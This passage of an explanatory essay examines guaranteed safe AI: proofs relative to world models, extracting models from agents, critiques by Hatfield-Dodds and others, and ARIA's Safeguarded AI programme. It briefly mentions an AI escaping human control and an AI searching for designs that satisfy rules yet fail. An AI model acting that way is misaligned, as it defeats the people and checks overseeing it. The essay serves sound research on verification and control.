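The method was partly a response to attacks on some formally verified systems, which exploited physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs that extend down to the hardware. Their "provable contracts" are secure devices that check a formal condition before allowing an action. One example is a laboratory machine that will not synthesise DNA without a proof of safety. A powerful AI could find the proofs, and people would not have to trust it, because checking a proof takes only a few hundred lines of code. The checker would catch any faulty step in a proof, but not a false assumption about the world.

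Much of this remains to be done. Tegmark and Omohundro list the error bounds among their open research problems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computing demands to be immense, and would reduce them by building large models out of smaller, approximate modules.

Another objection, raised by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and reproduced in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a fairly good answer. Current theories appear to be completely accurate in certain domains, and the remaining gaps, such as quantum gravity, seem irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification can then require the system to stay within those domains.

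A harder problem is that physics alone doesn't describe the present state of the world, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people have to infer from data because they can't deduce them from physical laws. Nor can they deduce from those laws whether a cat is asleep on the stairs. Even a level 4 model therefore needs a part that comes from observation, and that part needs its own evidence.

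Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controlling AI more capable than people. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. The argument works for a program on an idealised computer, which the axioms can describe completely. It is weaker for a robot in a kitchen, where a safety property may lack a proof only because it fails in kitchens that satisfy the axioms but do not exist.

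### People as sets of possibilities

Many world models will have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both interpretably and very accurately, and they point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, where the world model lists the actions a person might take, without necessarily assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. Katz and colleagues' verifier similarly covers every allowed value of the generator's latent variables.

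The person in bed might lie still, sit up or reach for the bowl. If the robot keeps a locked lid on the soup until the bowl is on the table, the soup won't spill on the person in any of these cases, so nobody has to predict which will happen. Nondeterminism also helps with the drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars. A model that allowed for aggressive driving from the start would still be correct after drivers changed, unlike one fitted only to their earlier behaviour.

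The difficulty is deciding what the model should leave out. A person could unlock the lid and pour the soup over their own legs. If the model allows that, no delivery can be proved safe and the robot is useless. If it doesn't, the proof depends on an assumption about what people choose to do. Assumptions about people's physical limits, such as how fast they can move, are easier to defend.

Nondeterminism therefore seems least useful where harm depends on somebody's decision. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and note that this would require a very detailed world model because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the world. A listener who might do anything could turn almost any advice into harm, so a verifier that allowed for every possible reaction would have to reject nearly every answer. This is an inference about the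 method's limits, and narrower sets of reactions might work better if someone could justify them.

### Putting uncertainty into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can and should include its own uncertainty. The verifier then takes that uncertainty into account, and the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is their answer to the possible objection that the world is too complex for this approach, for instance because chaotic processes are unpredictable even in principle.

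Safety often requires only limits on what can happen, which is a good answer to the objection that chaotic systems can't be predicted. Nobody can predict the path of each bubble in a pan of boiling water, but a model can still put safe limits on where the water will splash.

Allowing for uncertainty in the world model is a weaker answer to omissions. The formal definition starts from a fixed set *S* of world states, and a world model returns probability distributions over observations and the states in *S*. Builders can make the model as uncertain as they like about which state comes next, but if no state in *S* includes a cat, none of those distributions can give a cat any probability. Builders could add a state called "something else", but they would then have to decide what might happen in it, and the proof fails if they allow anything to happen.

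Including uncertainty in the world model can keep a guarantee from being overstated, at least where the builders know what they are unsure about. The resulting guarantee may still be too weak to be useful.

### What a dangerous AI would have to know

In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI escapes human control by making complicated plans and carrying them out reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the world is predictable enough for that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

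A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) supports them. *General agents contain world models* proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. The paper also shows how to extract the model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

Suppose a robot slips on a wet floor with an unknown probability *P* per step. A questioner offers it two ways to succeed: it can turn left and then slip at most 30 times over the next 100 wet steps, or turn right and then slip more than 30 times. The robot cannot control its slips, so a competent robot picks whichever result is more likely. If *P* is 0.2, it turns left. The questioner repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 30, and the robot switches sides at around 20, which reveals that *P* is about 0.2. Doing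 this for every state and action produces a complete table of estimated transition probabilities.

The accuracy of the table depends on the agent's ability. Let *n* be the largest number of sub-goals in the goals it can handle, and let *δ* be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then

*error in P* ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

More capable agents therefore contain better models, which is encouraging because people worry most about those agents. The theorem gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues proved that such agents need not contain a model at all.

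The formula also implies that the extracted model's errors are largest, relative to the true probability, for rare events. For an agent with *δ* = 0 and *n* = 101, the error in a probability of 0.2 is at most about 0.06. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error can reach 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the table could give it as zero. To guarantee an estimate within 10 per cent of that probability, the agent would have to handle goals with about 200,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions. Serious accidents are often rare, so a safety proof may depend on the table's entries for these transitions.

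A verifier also needs a more broadly accurate world model than a planner does, because it has to account for every dangerous plan. An AI could reliably carry out one such plan with a model that is accurate for the situations that plan involves and poor elsewhere. The theorem avoids this objection only because it assumes competence across a broad set of goals, which a dangerous AI might not have.

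### Getting at the model inside an agent

Even if a capable agent contains an accurate model, the verifier still has to extract it. Richens and colleagues present their extraction method as a help to proposals like guaranteed safe AI, but leave scalable versions to future work. They tested a simplified version on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, a better result than the theorem guarantees. By comparison, the braking car's 10,000-cell grid with five brake settings would have up to 500 million transition probabilities, even without modeling the camera images.

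The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last condition and also allows agents that act partly at random, but its error bound is looser and it requires *δ* to be below one half. The proof works only if the goals refer to the real state of the world, because an agent can be optimal at goals about its own observations without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot that learns to make its camera show a full bowl of soup may learn little about where the soup is. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly.

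The extraction method has two further problems, although neither paper presents them as objections to guaranteed safe AI. First, the questioner has to state goals in terms of known states, so someone must list the states beforehand. If the list has no state for cats, the questioner will never ask about them, even if the agent has learned about them. Second, the error bound depends on *δ*, and establishing *δ* means finding out how well the agent performs in the real environment across many long goals, which is the kind of evidence the model was supposed to replace.

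Timing also matters, because someone has to build the capable agent before anyone can extract its model, and the agent may be dangerous by then. Tegmark and Omohundro have a similar worry about a related plan, in which an AI writes out its own knowledge as verifiable code. They suspect that this would take at least human-level general intelligence, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro prefer to have a second AI examine the inside of the first one's network.

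### Stating the assumptions

Any method for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model at least makes them explicit. In other safety-critical industries, developers must specify the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and regulators can then challenge those assumptions. Someone who relies on a million miles of test driving also assumes that future roads will resemble past ones, but may never write that down.

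This argument is persuasive as a comparison with testing, especially for models at level 3 and above. An expert who reads the taxiing equations can see that they assume no wind. At level 1, an expert has much less to read. The assumption behind the runway generator can be stated in a sentence, but a regulator cannot use that sentence to find the views for which the assumption is false.

Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure this either. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that such a model can be built, because it would also be true if no method could provide a guarantee for systems that act in the open world.

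Dalrymple and colleagues mention one alternative, which is to extract a readable version of the AI's decision-making and prove things about it directly, without a separate world model. They suspect that the world model will often be simpler, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. But chess has complete rules that people wrote down in advance, and so do most of the domains where this comparison clearly favours the world model. For a household with people in it, their own remark about human behaviour suggests that the world model might have to be as complex as the AI. They regard the choice between the two approaches as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

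## The case that the problem recurs and grows worse

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof relative to a world model has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". He maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, and Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for his feedback on their paper. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks some papers claim too much for it.

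Hatfield-Dodds separates four levels: properties, which should always or never be true; a specification, which describes what a system does; an implementation, which does it; and reality. For the soup-carrying robot, the property is that nobody gets scalded, the specification is a formula about soup and people, the implementation is the control program, and reality is an actual kitchen. A proof can connect the program to the formula but not the formula to the kitchen, so anyone who relies on the proof still needs convincing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers worked on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

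The objection applies equally to the runway proof, although he does not discuss image generators. The comparison below is an inference from the shared form of the two proofs.

| Role in the proof | Taxiing aircraft | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model | Learned generator, plus two motion equations | World model |
| System to verify | Steering controller | AI system |
| Requirement | Runway limits, 10 metres either side of the centreline | Safety specification |
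| Evidence for the model | Sample of 10,000 simulator images | Observations, experiments and scientific knowledge |
| Unproved premise | Every camera image lies close to a generated one | The world model includes every relevant effect |

A proof relative to a world model is still worth having if checking the world model is easier than checking the AI directly. An engineer can read a well-written world model line by line, and other builders can reuse it, as two teams reused the braking car's generator. Threat modelling also has the weakness that Hatfield-Dodds sees in world models, since an analyst can omit the cat from a list of threats as easily as from a world model. But critics think that for the worst dangers, checking the world model is harder than checking the AI.

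### Rules, starting data and what remains of the guarantee

A proof about a system needs a complete set of rules for that system. Chess and computer programs have such rules. Tegmark and Omohundro write that physical, digital and social systems can all be "precisely modeled as formal systems". Critics accept this for digital systems and little else. Nobody has a complete set of rules for how a virus spreads through a body or how a rumour spreads through a town.

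Engineers who verify real machines make much smaller claims. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but only for programming errors. The check could not rule out a torn parachute or a faulty transistor in the lander's computer, and about half of all missions to Mars have failed, for many reasons besides software. Researchers have also verified parts of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, assuming that the aircraft follow its instructions and don't break down.

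Builders of a world model need starting data as well as rules, and data about people is very hard to collect. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up more than a million petabytes, and it would show only how the cells connect, not what the person believes. A proof that a chatbot will never mislead anyone might need such data, unlike a proof about soup, because whether a true sentence misleads depends on what the reader already thinks.

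Critics conclude that builders can at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Guaranteed safe AI partly allows for this, because its definition accepts a bound on the probability of failure instead of certainty. But some dangers require a very small bound. If a DNA synthesiser has a one in a hundred chance of producing a pathogen per use, the chance that it produces at least one pathogen over a hundred independent uses is 63 per cent. The risk could be higher if someone deliberately chooses sequences to cause harm.

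Settling for a lower probability of safety may not make the modelling much easier, either. Proving that a synthesiser is safe even half the time would still require predicting what its products do inside a body. But some proofs need hardly any world model, such as a proof that a robot carrying only a spoonful of soup can't scald anyone badly.

The proof may also apply to a different machine from the one in use. A buyer can check a proof with a short program, but cannot easily check that a physical circuit board matches the one in the proof. Somebody using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. The runway proof largely avoids this difficulty, because the verifier can work on the same file that engineers would load onto the aircraft. For physical devices, Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on secure hardware that runs only approved code, but somebody would have to inspect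 that hardware too.

### Where the parallel breaks

So far the two cases look alike, except that one model is much bigger. The runway case also had several advantages that a world model for advanced AI would lack. The comparisons that follow are mostly inferences, because neither group of researchers wrote about the other case.

Katz and colleagues could describe the aircraft's state with two numbers. The choice was uncontroversial because the aim was to stay on the runway, and the distance from the centreline is enough to tell whether the aircraft has done so. The open world has no agreed list of state variables. Even for a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover the car's other components, other road users and their behaviour, the layout of the road, the time of day, the weather, and people's preferences and objectives, most of which would take many variables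 to describe.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The runway grid divides two variables into 16,384 cells, and dividing ten variables as finely would give about 10²¹. Better methods can avoid checking every cell, but they don't provide evidence about combinations of values that nobody has observed.

Builders of a world model also have to choose its level of detail. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. If engineers had tried to prove beforehand that the ship would not hit the bridge, they could have modeled its power system with an ordinary circuit diagram. Such a diagram leaves out power supply failures, so the proof would have been easy but worthless. A proof at the level of atoms would have been impossible. The engineers would have had to choose a level in between, and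 there is no rule for deciding which level includes everything that matters.

A safety specification is also written at some level of description. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, observes that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models. Particle physics, for example, has no variable for an injury. If builders replace their world model with a more accurate one, the new model may not contain the things their specification refers to. The paper calls this an ontological crisis. The runway proof does not face this problem, because a better model of the runway would still have a centreline.

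In the runway proof, the hand-written motion equations also limit the errors that a bad picture can cause. If the verifier discarded the generator and allowed every steering angle the wheels can reach, the result would still be valid, though too weak to be useful. When the model of motion is learned as well, it can be wrong about anything. It could predict, for example, that soup will stay in a tipped bowl. The verifier would carry that error into the next step and check for danger in a future that will not happen.

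Evidence about dynamics is also harder to collect. Katz and colleagues could place their simulated aircraft wherever they liked, but to learn how the world responds to an AI system's actions, somebody has to take those actions or find cases where somebody already has. Some experiments, such as releasing 10,000 viruses to see which ones spread, are too dangerous to run.

People and other AI systems, unlike a runway, may respond to being modelled. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping the route of an unfinished road while the construction crew reads the map and deliberately builds a different route, so no map of the road can be accurate. Real cases are usually milder. A proof for delivery robots might assume that nobody steps in front of them on purpose, but once teenagers learn that the robots always stop, some will do it for fun.

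Game theorists handle the extreme version with randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the opponent's move can beat it, so any definite prediction becomes wrong once the opponent knows it. The prediction that each player chooses each move at random a third of the time still holds, because neither player gains by departing from it, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach assumes the players already know what their world looks like and doesn't explain how they would learn it. A newer method lets agents reason about one another without contradiction, but it assumes they have unlimited computing power.

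A world model could avoid the paradox by allowing for every possible response, but the verifier may then approve nothing, as in the example of the person who might unlock the soup's lid.

Finally, deployment changes the conditions that builders fitted the model to. One taxiing aircraft barely changes the runway. But suppose builders fit a world model to today's homes, prove a household robot safe relative to that model, and sell a million of the robots. Owners rearrange their furniture to suit the robots, pets behave differently around them, and frail people who would have moved into care stay at home. Homes like those in the model become rare, partly because the proof persuaded people to buy the robots.

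This undermines the statistical evidence in particular. The pendulum theorem could assume that new swings resemble the recorded ones, because verifying a controller does not change the pendulum. Builders can collect new data after the robots arrive, but by then the robots have been acting under the old proof.

### Whether the truth is among the hypotheses

Many results about learning assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses considered and has a probability above zero. This assumption corresponds to the premise that every real situation lies in *M*. A Bayesian world model may still predict well when the assumption fails, which makes the failure hard to notice.

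Suppose a learner gives theory *h* a starting weight of π(*h*). The probability it assigns to any data *D* is a weighted sum over all its theories, so it is at least the part that comes from *h*:

*P*(*D*) ≥ π(*h*) × *P*(*D* | *h*)

Taking logarithms and measuring loss as −log *P*(*D*), we get

*learner's total loss* ≤ *loss of theory h* + log(1/π(*h*)).

The last term doesn't grow with the number of predictions. If a theory starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the learner's total loss exceeds that theory's by at most about 6.9. This holds even if every theory is false.

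Without realisability, most other guarantees can fail too. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong: the weights may oscillate forever, the stated probabilities may not match real frequencies, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and the learner may misjudge hidden variables or fail to identify what causes what.

An invented example shows the oscillation. The soup robot is learning which hand a person uses to reach for the bowl. One theory gives the left hand a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 40 per cent, but the person actually uses each hand half the time. Each left-hand reach multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each right-hand reach divides them by 1.5. After 400 reaches, a typical difference between the two counts is 20, which makes the odds about 3,300 to one in favour of one theory. The robot is then almost certain of a false theory,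 and after enough further reaches it will become almost certain of the other, which is also false.

A verifier that trusted those weights would base its bound almost entirely on one wrong theory, and it could not detect the mistake from the weights alone.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why realisability is hard to achieve. They compare a man playing a video game with a robot acting in the world. The man is outside the game, and they imagine him able to hold all of it in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. The robot is part of its environment and smaller than it. An exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the robot, including the model in the robot's head, so the robot's head cannot hold it. AIXI, the standard mathematical ideal of a learning agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI,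 so, like the man, it is outside the environments it considers.

Their argument is about an agent's own beliefs, and applying it to a verifier's world model is a further inference. The two cases do look similar, because the world model would run on computers inside the world it describes. That world also contains the AI, the verifier, and the people who decide what to do after seeing the proof, so an exact model of it is infeasible.

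A safety proof does not need an exact model, though. The two-centimetre limit on the soup's surface can hold even if no computer could track every molecule in the bowl. A small model can cover everything the real system might do if it is coarse enough, but it will then also include things the system cannot do. The argument from size is therefore strongest against learned models that give a single best estimate, and weakest against deliberate over-approximations whose limits somebody can justify.

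Demski and Garrabrant qualify this by noting that a small agent might hold the right laws and starting conditions in compact form, yet be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Such a world model would omit nothing, but the verifier could not finish calculating its consequences.

### Proving a DNA sequence harmless

Tegmark and Omohundro consider a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make its DNA. To prevent this, they propose synthesis machines that require a proof of safety and design software that would reject any design that was not "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a similar system, which would verify that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. Its world model would describe the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

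Hatfield-Dodds says that the first proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He mentions recently discovered RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. He adds that the proof would need quantum chemistry.

Such a proof would have to establish which molecules a cell might make from the sequence, what those molecules do in different tissues, whether the result can spread from person to person, and what a clever person could combine it with. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated than that one, and some diseases take years to appear. A proof might not need a full simulation if biologists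 could find simple limits on what a sequence can do, but nobody has shown what those limits would be.

The specification is also a problem. Young (2025) uses information theory to argue, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. The example of DNA gives this argument some support, because the same piece of a virus can be used in a vaccine or a weapon.

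Defenders can fairly say that some of their proposals are easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list, and proving that it does so requires no biology. Compiling the list does require biology, however, and the machine will make any dangerous sequence that the list omits.

It helps to list permitted sequences instead of forbidden ones. If the machine makes only sequences that a regulator has approved and signed, an unknown pathogen gets no signature. The errors are then mostly delays to harmless research that is awaiting approval. This seems a sensible way to run a synthesiser, but the proof establishes only that the machine obeys the regulator. It does not establish that an approved sequence is harmless, which was the claim Hatfield-Dodds attacked.

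### Proving that a program triggers no flaw in someone else's server

In the next example, every part follows exact rules and no biology is involved. Suppose a program has to exchange messages with servers all over the internet, and its builders want to prove that it never triggers an unknown flaw in any of them. One server runs an old version of a database with a bug that nobody has found.

Programmers can already prove some useful things about a program, such as that it never writes outside its own memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Those statements concern the program alone. The new statement concerns everything the program might contact:

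*for every server s and every series of requests r that the program can send, r does not make s fail.*

The builders would need the code of every such server, but they have it for very few. They would also need to define failure for each one. A crash is easy to define, but a server that returns another customer's records may seem to work normally. Forbidding malformed requests would not be enough, because a flaw may appear only after a particular series of ordinary requests.

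If the builders had one server's code and a definition of its failures, they would face a large but familiar verification problem. In the general case, they can't cover every server the program might contact. They could assume that a server might respond to any request in any way, but then no request would count as safe. They could also forbid the program to send anything, which would be safe but would make the program useless.

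The DNA example has the same structure, with a body in place of the server, but every part of it is harder. Nobody wrote the body's code, nobody can read all of it, and no two bodies are exactly the same.

### How far physics goes

Defenders of provable safety answer the complaint about missing rules by arguing that physicists have already found them. Current theory agrees with experiments at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts. Engineers have built on this theory with precise models of fluids, electrical circuits and elastic materials, and researchers have begun to translate such models into languages that a proof checker can read.

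Nor does a proof always require a simulation. Consider a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with no friction. Its total energy *E* stays constant:

½*mv*² + ½*kx*² = *E*

Since the first term can't be negative, the distance *x* from the resting point can't exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With one joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, we can show that the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of that point without calculating its path.

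This is a good answer to the claim that the basic laws are unknown, and critics who say that physics has no complete rules for everyday matter probably overstate their case. But the spring has a conserved quantity that directly limits what we care about, and no one has a comparable quantity for disease or persuasion.

Describing ordinary objects with the basic laws also takes several layers of approximation, and engineers choose different ones for an optical fibre and a gearbox. They fill many of the gaps with measurements, such as tables of how much load a ball bearing can stand. Those tables are reliable for bearings like those already tested. Likewise, people tend to write design rules for designers who want the bridge to stand up, whereas an AI might search for designs that satisfy the rules and still fail.

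The reply therefore supports world models of machines much better than world models of people. It also leaves the starting data to be collected.

### Designing systems for proof

The other main reply is that engineers can design systems to be easier to verify. Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. This seldom matters in practice, because programmers can write programs for which the answer is easy. If a search might run forever, the programmer can add a time limit and a safe action to take when time runs out, which makes it simple to prove that the search stops.

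Tegmark and Omohundro take this approach to advanced AI. They expect that powerful provably safe programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then turn those methods into ordinary code, preferably writing the code and its proof together.

This also answers part of Young's case. Young reports ongoing work on a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification, in which a system checks the meaning of its own behaviour, are NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but designers can choose cases they know how to solve.

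Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He is happy to use verified software wherever it performs better, but expects that some tasks will still need machine learning, and someone would have to deal with their risks. His doubt is about cost and performance, so better tools for writing verified code could remove it.

Designers can simplify a controller, but this does not make the generator more complete. The image-based controllers that Ma and colleagues trained to be easier to verify therefore still relied on an unproved assumption about the generator.

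Even a manufactured part can behave in ways that its designers' model leaves out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells. A proof that treats memory as a grid of ones and zeros assumes this cannot happen. Engineers can respond by also modelling the electrical behaviour of the chip, which is at least something they made.

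The reply works differently for the two disputed examples, because the server's owner could replace the old database with verified software, but nobody can replace the human body with one that is easier to verify. Replacing the database would remove that kind of flaw, whichever program accessed the server. Much of what Omohundro and others propose has this narrower aim of securing infrastructure.

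## The case for proving safety only in bounded domains

A proof relative to a model is worth having wherever someone can defend the model. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI therefore seek proofs only in settings that people have designed, can measure or can keep narrow. Nora Ammann takes roughly this position in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She thinks the approach suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety seems intractable. She also thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

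### What makes a domain bounded

Consider a firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network. The runway proof needed a learned generator because nobody could define the set *X* of realistic pictures. For a firewall, *X* can simply be every possible message. Most of those are garbage, but a firewall can reject garbage, whereas a controller cannot steer by a picture of noise. No attacker can send a message that is missing from the set of all messages, so this part of the environment model has no omissions. (The contrast is an inference from the two verification problems.)

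The proof can also cover any length of time. Suppose the requirement is that only messages with a valid signature have entered the network. The verifier proves that this is true when the firewall starts, and that if it is true before any message arrives, it is still true afterwards. The requirement therefore always holds, and the proof avoids the rounding that spoiled the braking proof after a hundred steps.

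The proof holds only if the processor runs the code as its manual describes, nobody has stolen a signing key, and nobody has plugged in a laptop behind the firewall. It also relies on a valid signature being the right test, so an angry employee with a genuine key gets through. But engineers can list these assumptions on one page and address most of them, for example by locking the server room. For hardware, they must also assume that the finished chip behaves like the verified design, which Rowhammer attacks show is not always true.

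An electricity grid is harder because it involves both physics and people. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a research programme at the British agency ARIA, lists criteria for early applications. Scientists should broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it in enough detail, and small differences in starting conditions should not make predictions unreliable. Ideally, the problem is hard only because the system has many interacting parts.

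Customers are less of a problem for a grid than for a robot carrying soup, because the grid responds to their total demand, which can be predicted without predicting what any one household does. Suppose a million households each have a 2 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. If they decide independently, about 20,000 kettles will be on, rarely more than about 400 above or below that. At half-time in a football final, though, the households no longer act independently, so that range is wrong. Engineers know to expect this during football matches, but they may not foresee other causes of synchronised demand, such as an app that starts every car charger when the price falls.

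A grid model also goes out of date, and Dalrymple lists keeping up with new rooftop solar panels as a separate task. A control system that relies on cameras may not count as bounded. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that vision systems are hard to verify formally and that designers have to prepare for events outside any known safe set.

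Researchers can sometimes try to bound a problem that has no obvious boundary. Critics say that proving a DNA sequence harmless would mean simulating a human body. Ammann replies that one could prove the narrower claim that a virus cannot get into human cells. The world model would pair every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and simulate each pair in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

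This is much easier than simulating a body, although Ammann says that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. The model could still be incomplete. The list of surface proteins would have to include rare variants, and checking one pair at a time could miss proteins that act together, such as the two different surface proteins that HIV normally uses to enter a cell. The claim would also not cover a sequence that codes for a poison.

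### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59m. Dalrymple (2023) set out the ambitious beliefs behind the programme in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*. He expected that people would eventually build auditable models that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. He also wrote that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible, and suggested using such AI to produce solutions that people could certify.

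The 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI against a world model before anyone deploys it. Language models, working with experts, would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification, and people would review every change. Other AI systems would train a controller for the task and search for a proof about it, which a small verified program would check. The controller would go into service only if, for every starting condition *C* that the model allows,

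*chance of an unsafe run from C ≤ p,*

where *p* is an agreed limit. One specification in the plan sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that somebody comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

Dalrymple described the world model as a "root of trust", so he wanted teams of people to audit it. He aimed to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing a grid or improving clinical trials. He also hoped, based on a simplified game-theoretic model, that the main players might find it in their own interest to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers, if gatekeepers could deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI and the world needed less than 15 years to build adequate defences against rogue AI.

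In November 2025, ARIA ended its search for the machine-learning team that was going to develop much of this. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted from the team would probably arrive soon anyway. He already thought ARIA would more likely than not select nobody, and he agreed when the agency's technology chief suggested stopping at once.

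ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. ARIA had wanted to show that deploying AI through a gatekeeper was much safer than offering it as a general-purpose chat service. This plan rested on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Rapid progress had falsified that hypothesis, and a gatekeeper gives little protection if anyone can use an equally dangerous AI without one.

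Ammann took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out the revised plan in a new thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The £18m once meant for machine learning went instead to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann gave faster AI progress as the reason. She added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

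Neither reason concerns the quality of world models. ARIA did not report finding that world models fail, and it said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, so the change of course is not evidence against them. But ARIA also cancelled the round in which teams would have deployed systems on the basis of such models, so the programme will probably produce less evidence in their favour than once seemed likely.

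Cybersecurity has a precedent that other domains lack. Under HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers built formally verified components into real machines, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that these components, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Such attacks complement a proof because they can also test its assumptions. The proofs required a great deal of human labour, which Ammann hopes AI can now do. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet.

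As proofs become easier to produce, other mistakes matter relatively more. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Even a perfect proof checker would not catch a specification that lets the wrong people in. This resembles Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that proofs move the problem elsewhere. Ammann's response is to fund tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases.

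In the new thesis, Ammann has a more modest aim for open-ended subjects such as the climate, epidemics and the economy. She wants models that people can audit rather than certified autonomous systems, and suggests that researchers may have to verify that these models are consistent instead of correct. A model of an epidemic may be free of contradictions but still wrong about the disease.

The early results that ARIA has described include work by a team led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains work, and began working with industrial partners. In its account, ARIA mentions no safety proof for a system in use.

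The cybersecurity projects started later. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20m for verified components, and Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, offered £2.5m to £3.5m per team, with proposals next due by 31 October 2026. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks what they build. ARIA requires the proofs to come with clearly stated threat models and assumptions.

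### Proving part and sampling the rest

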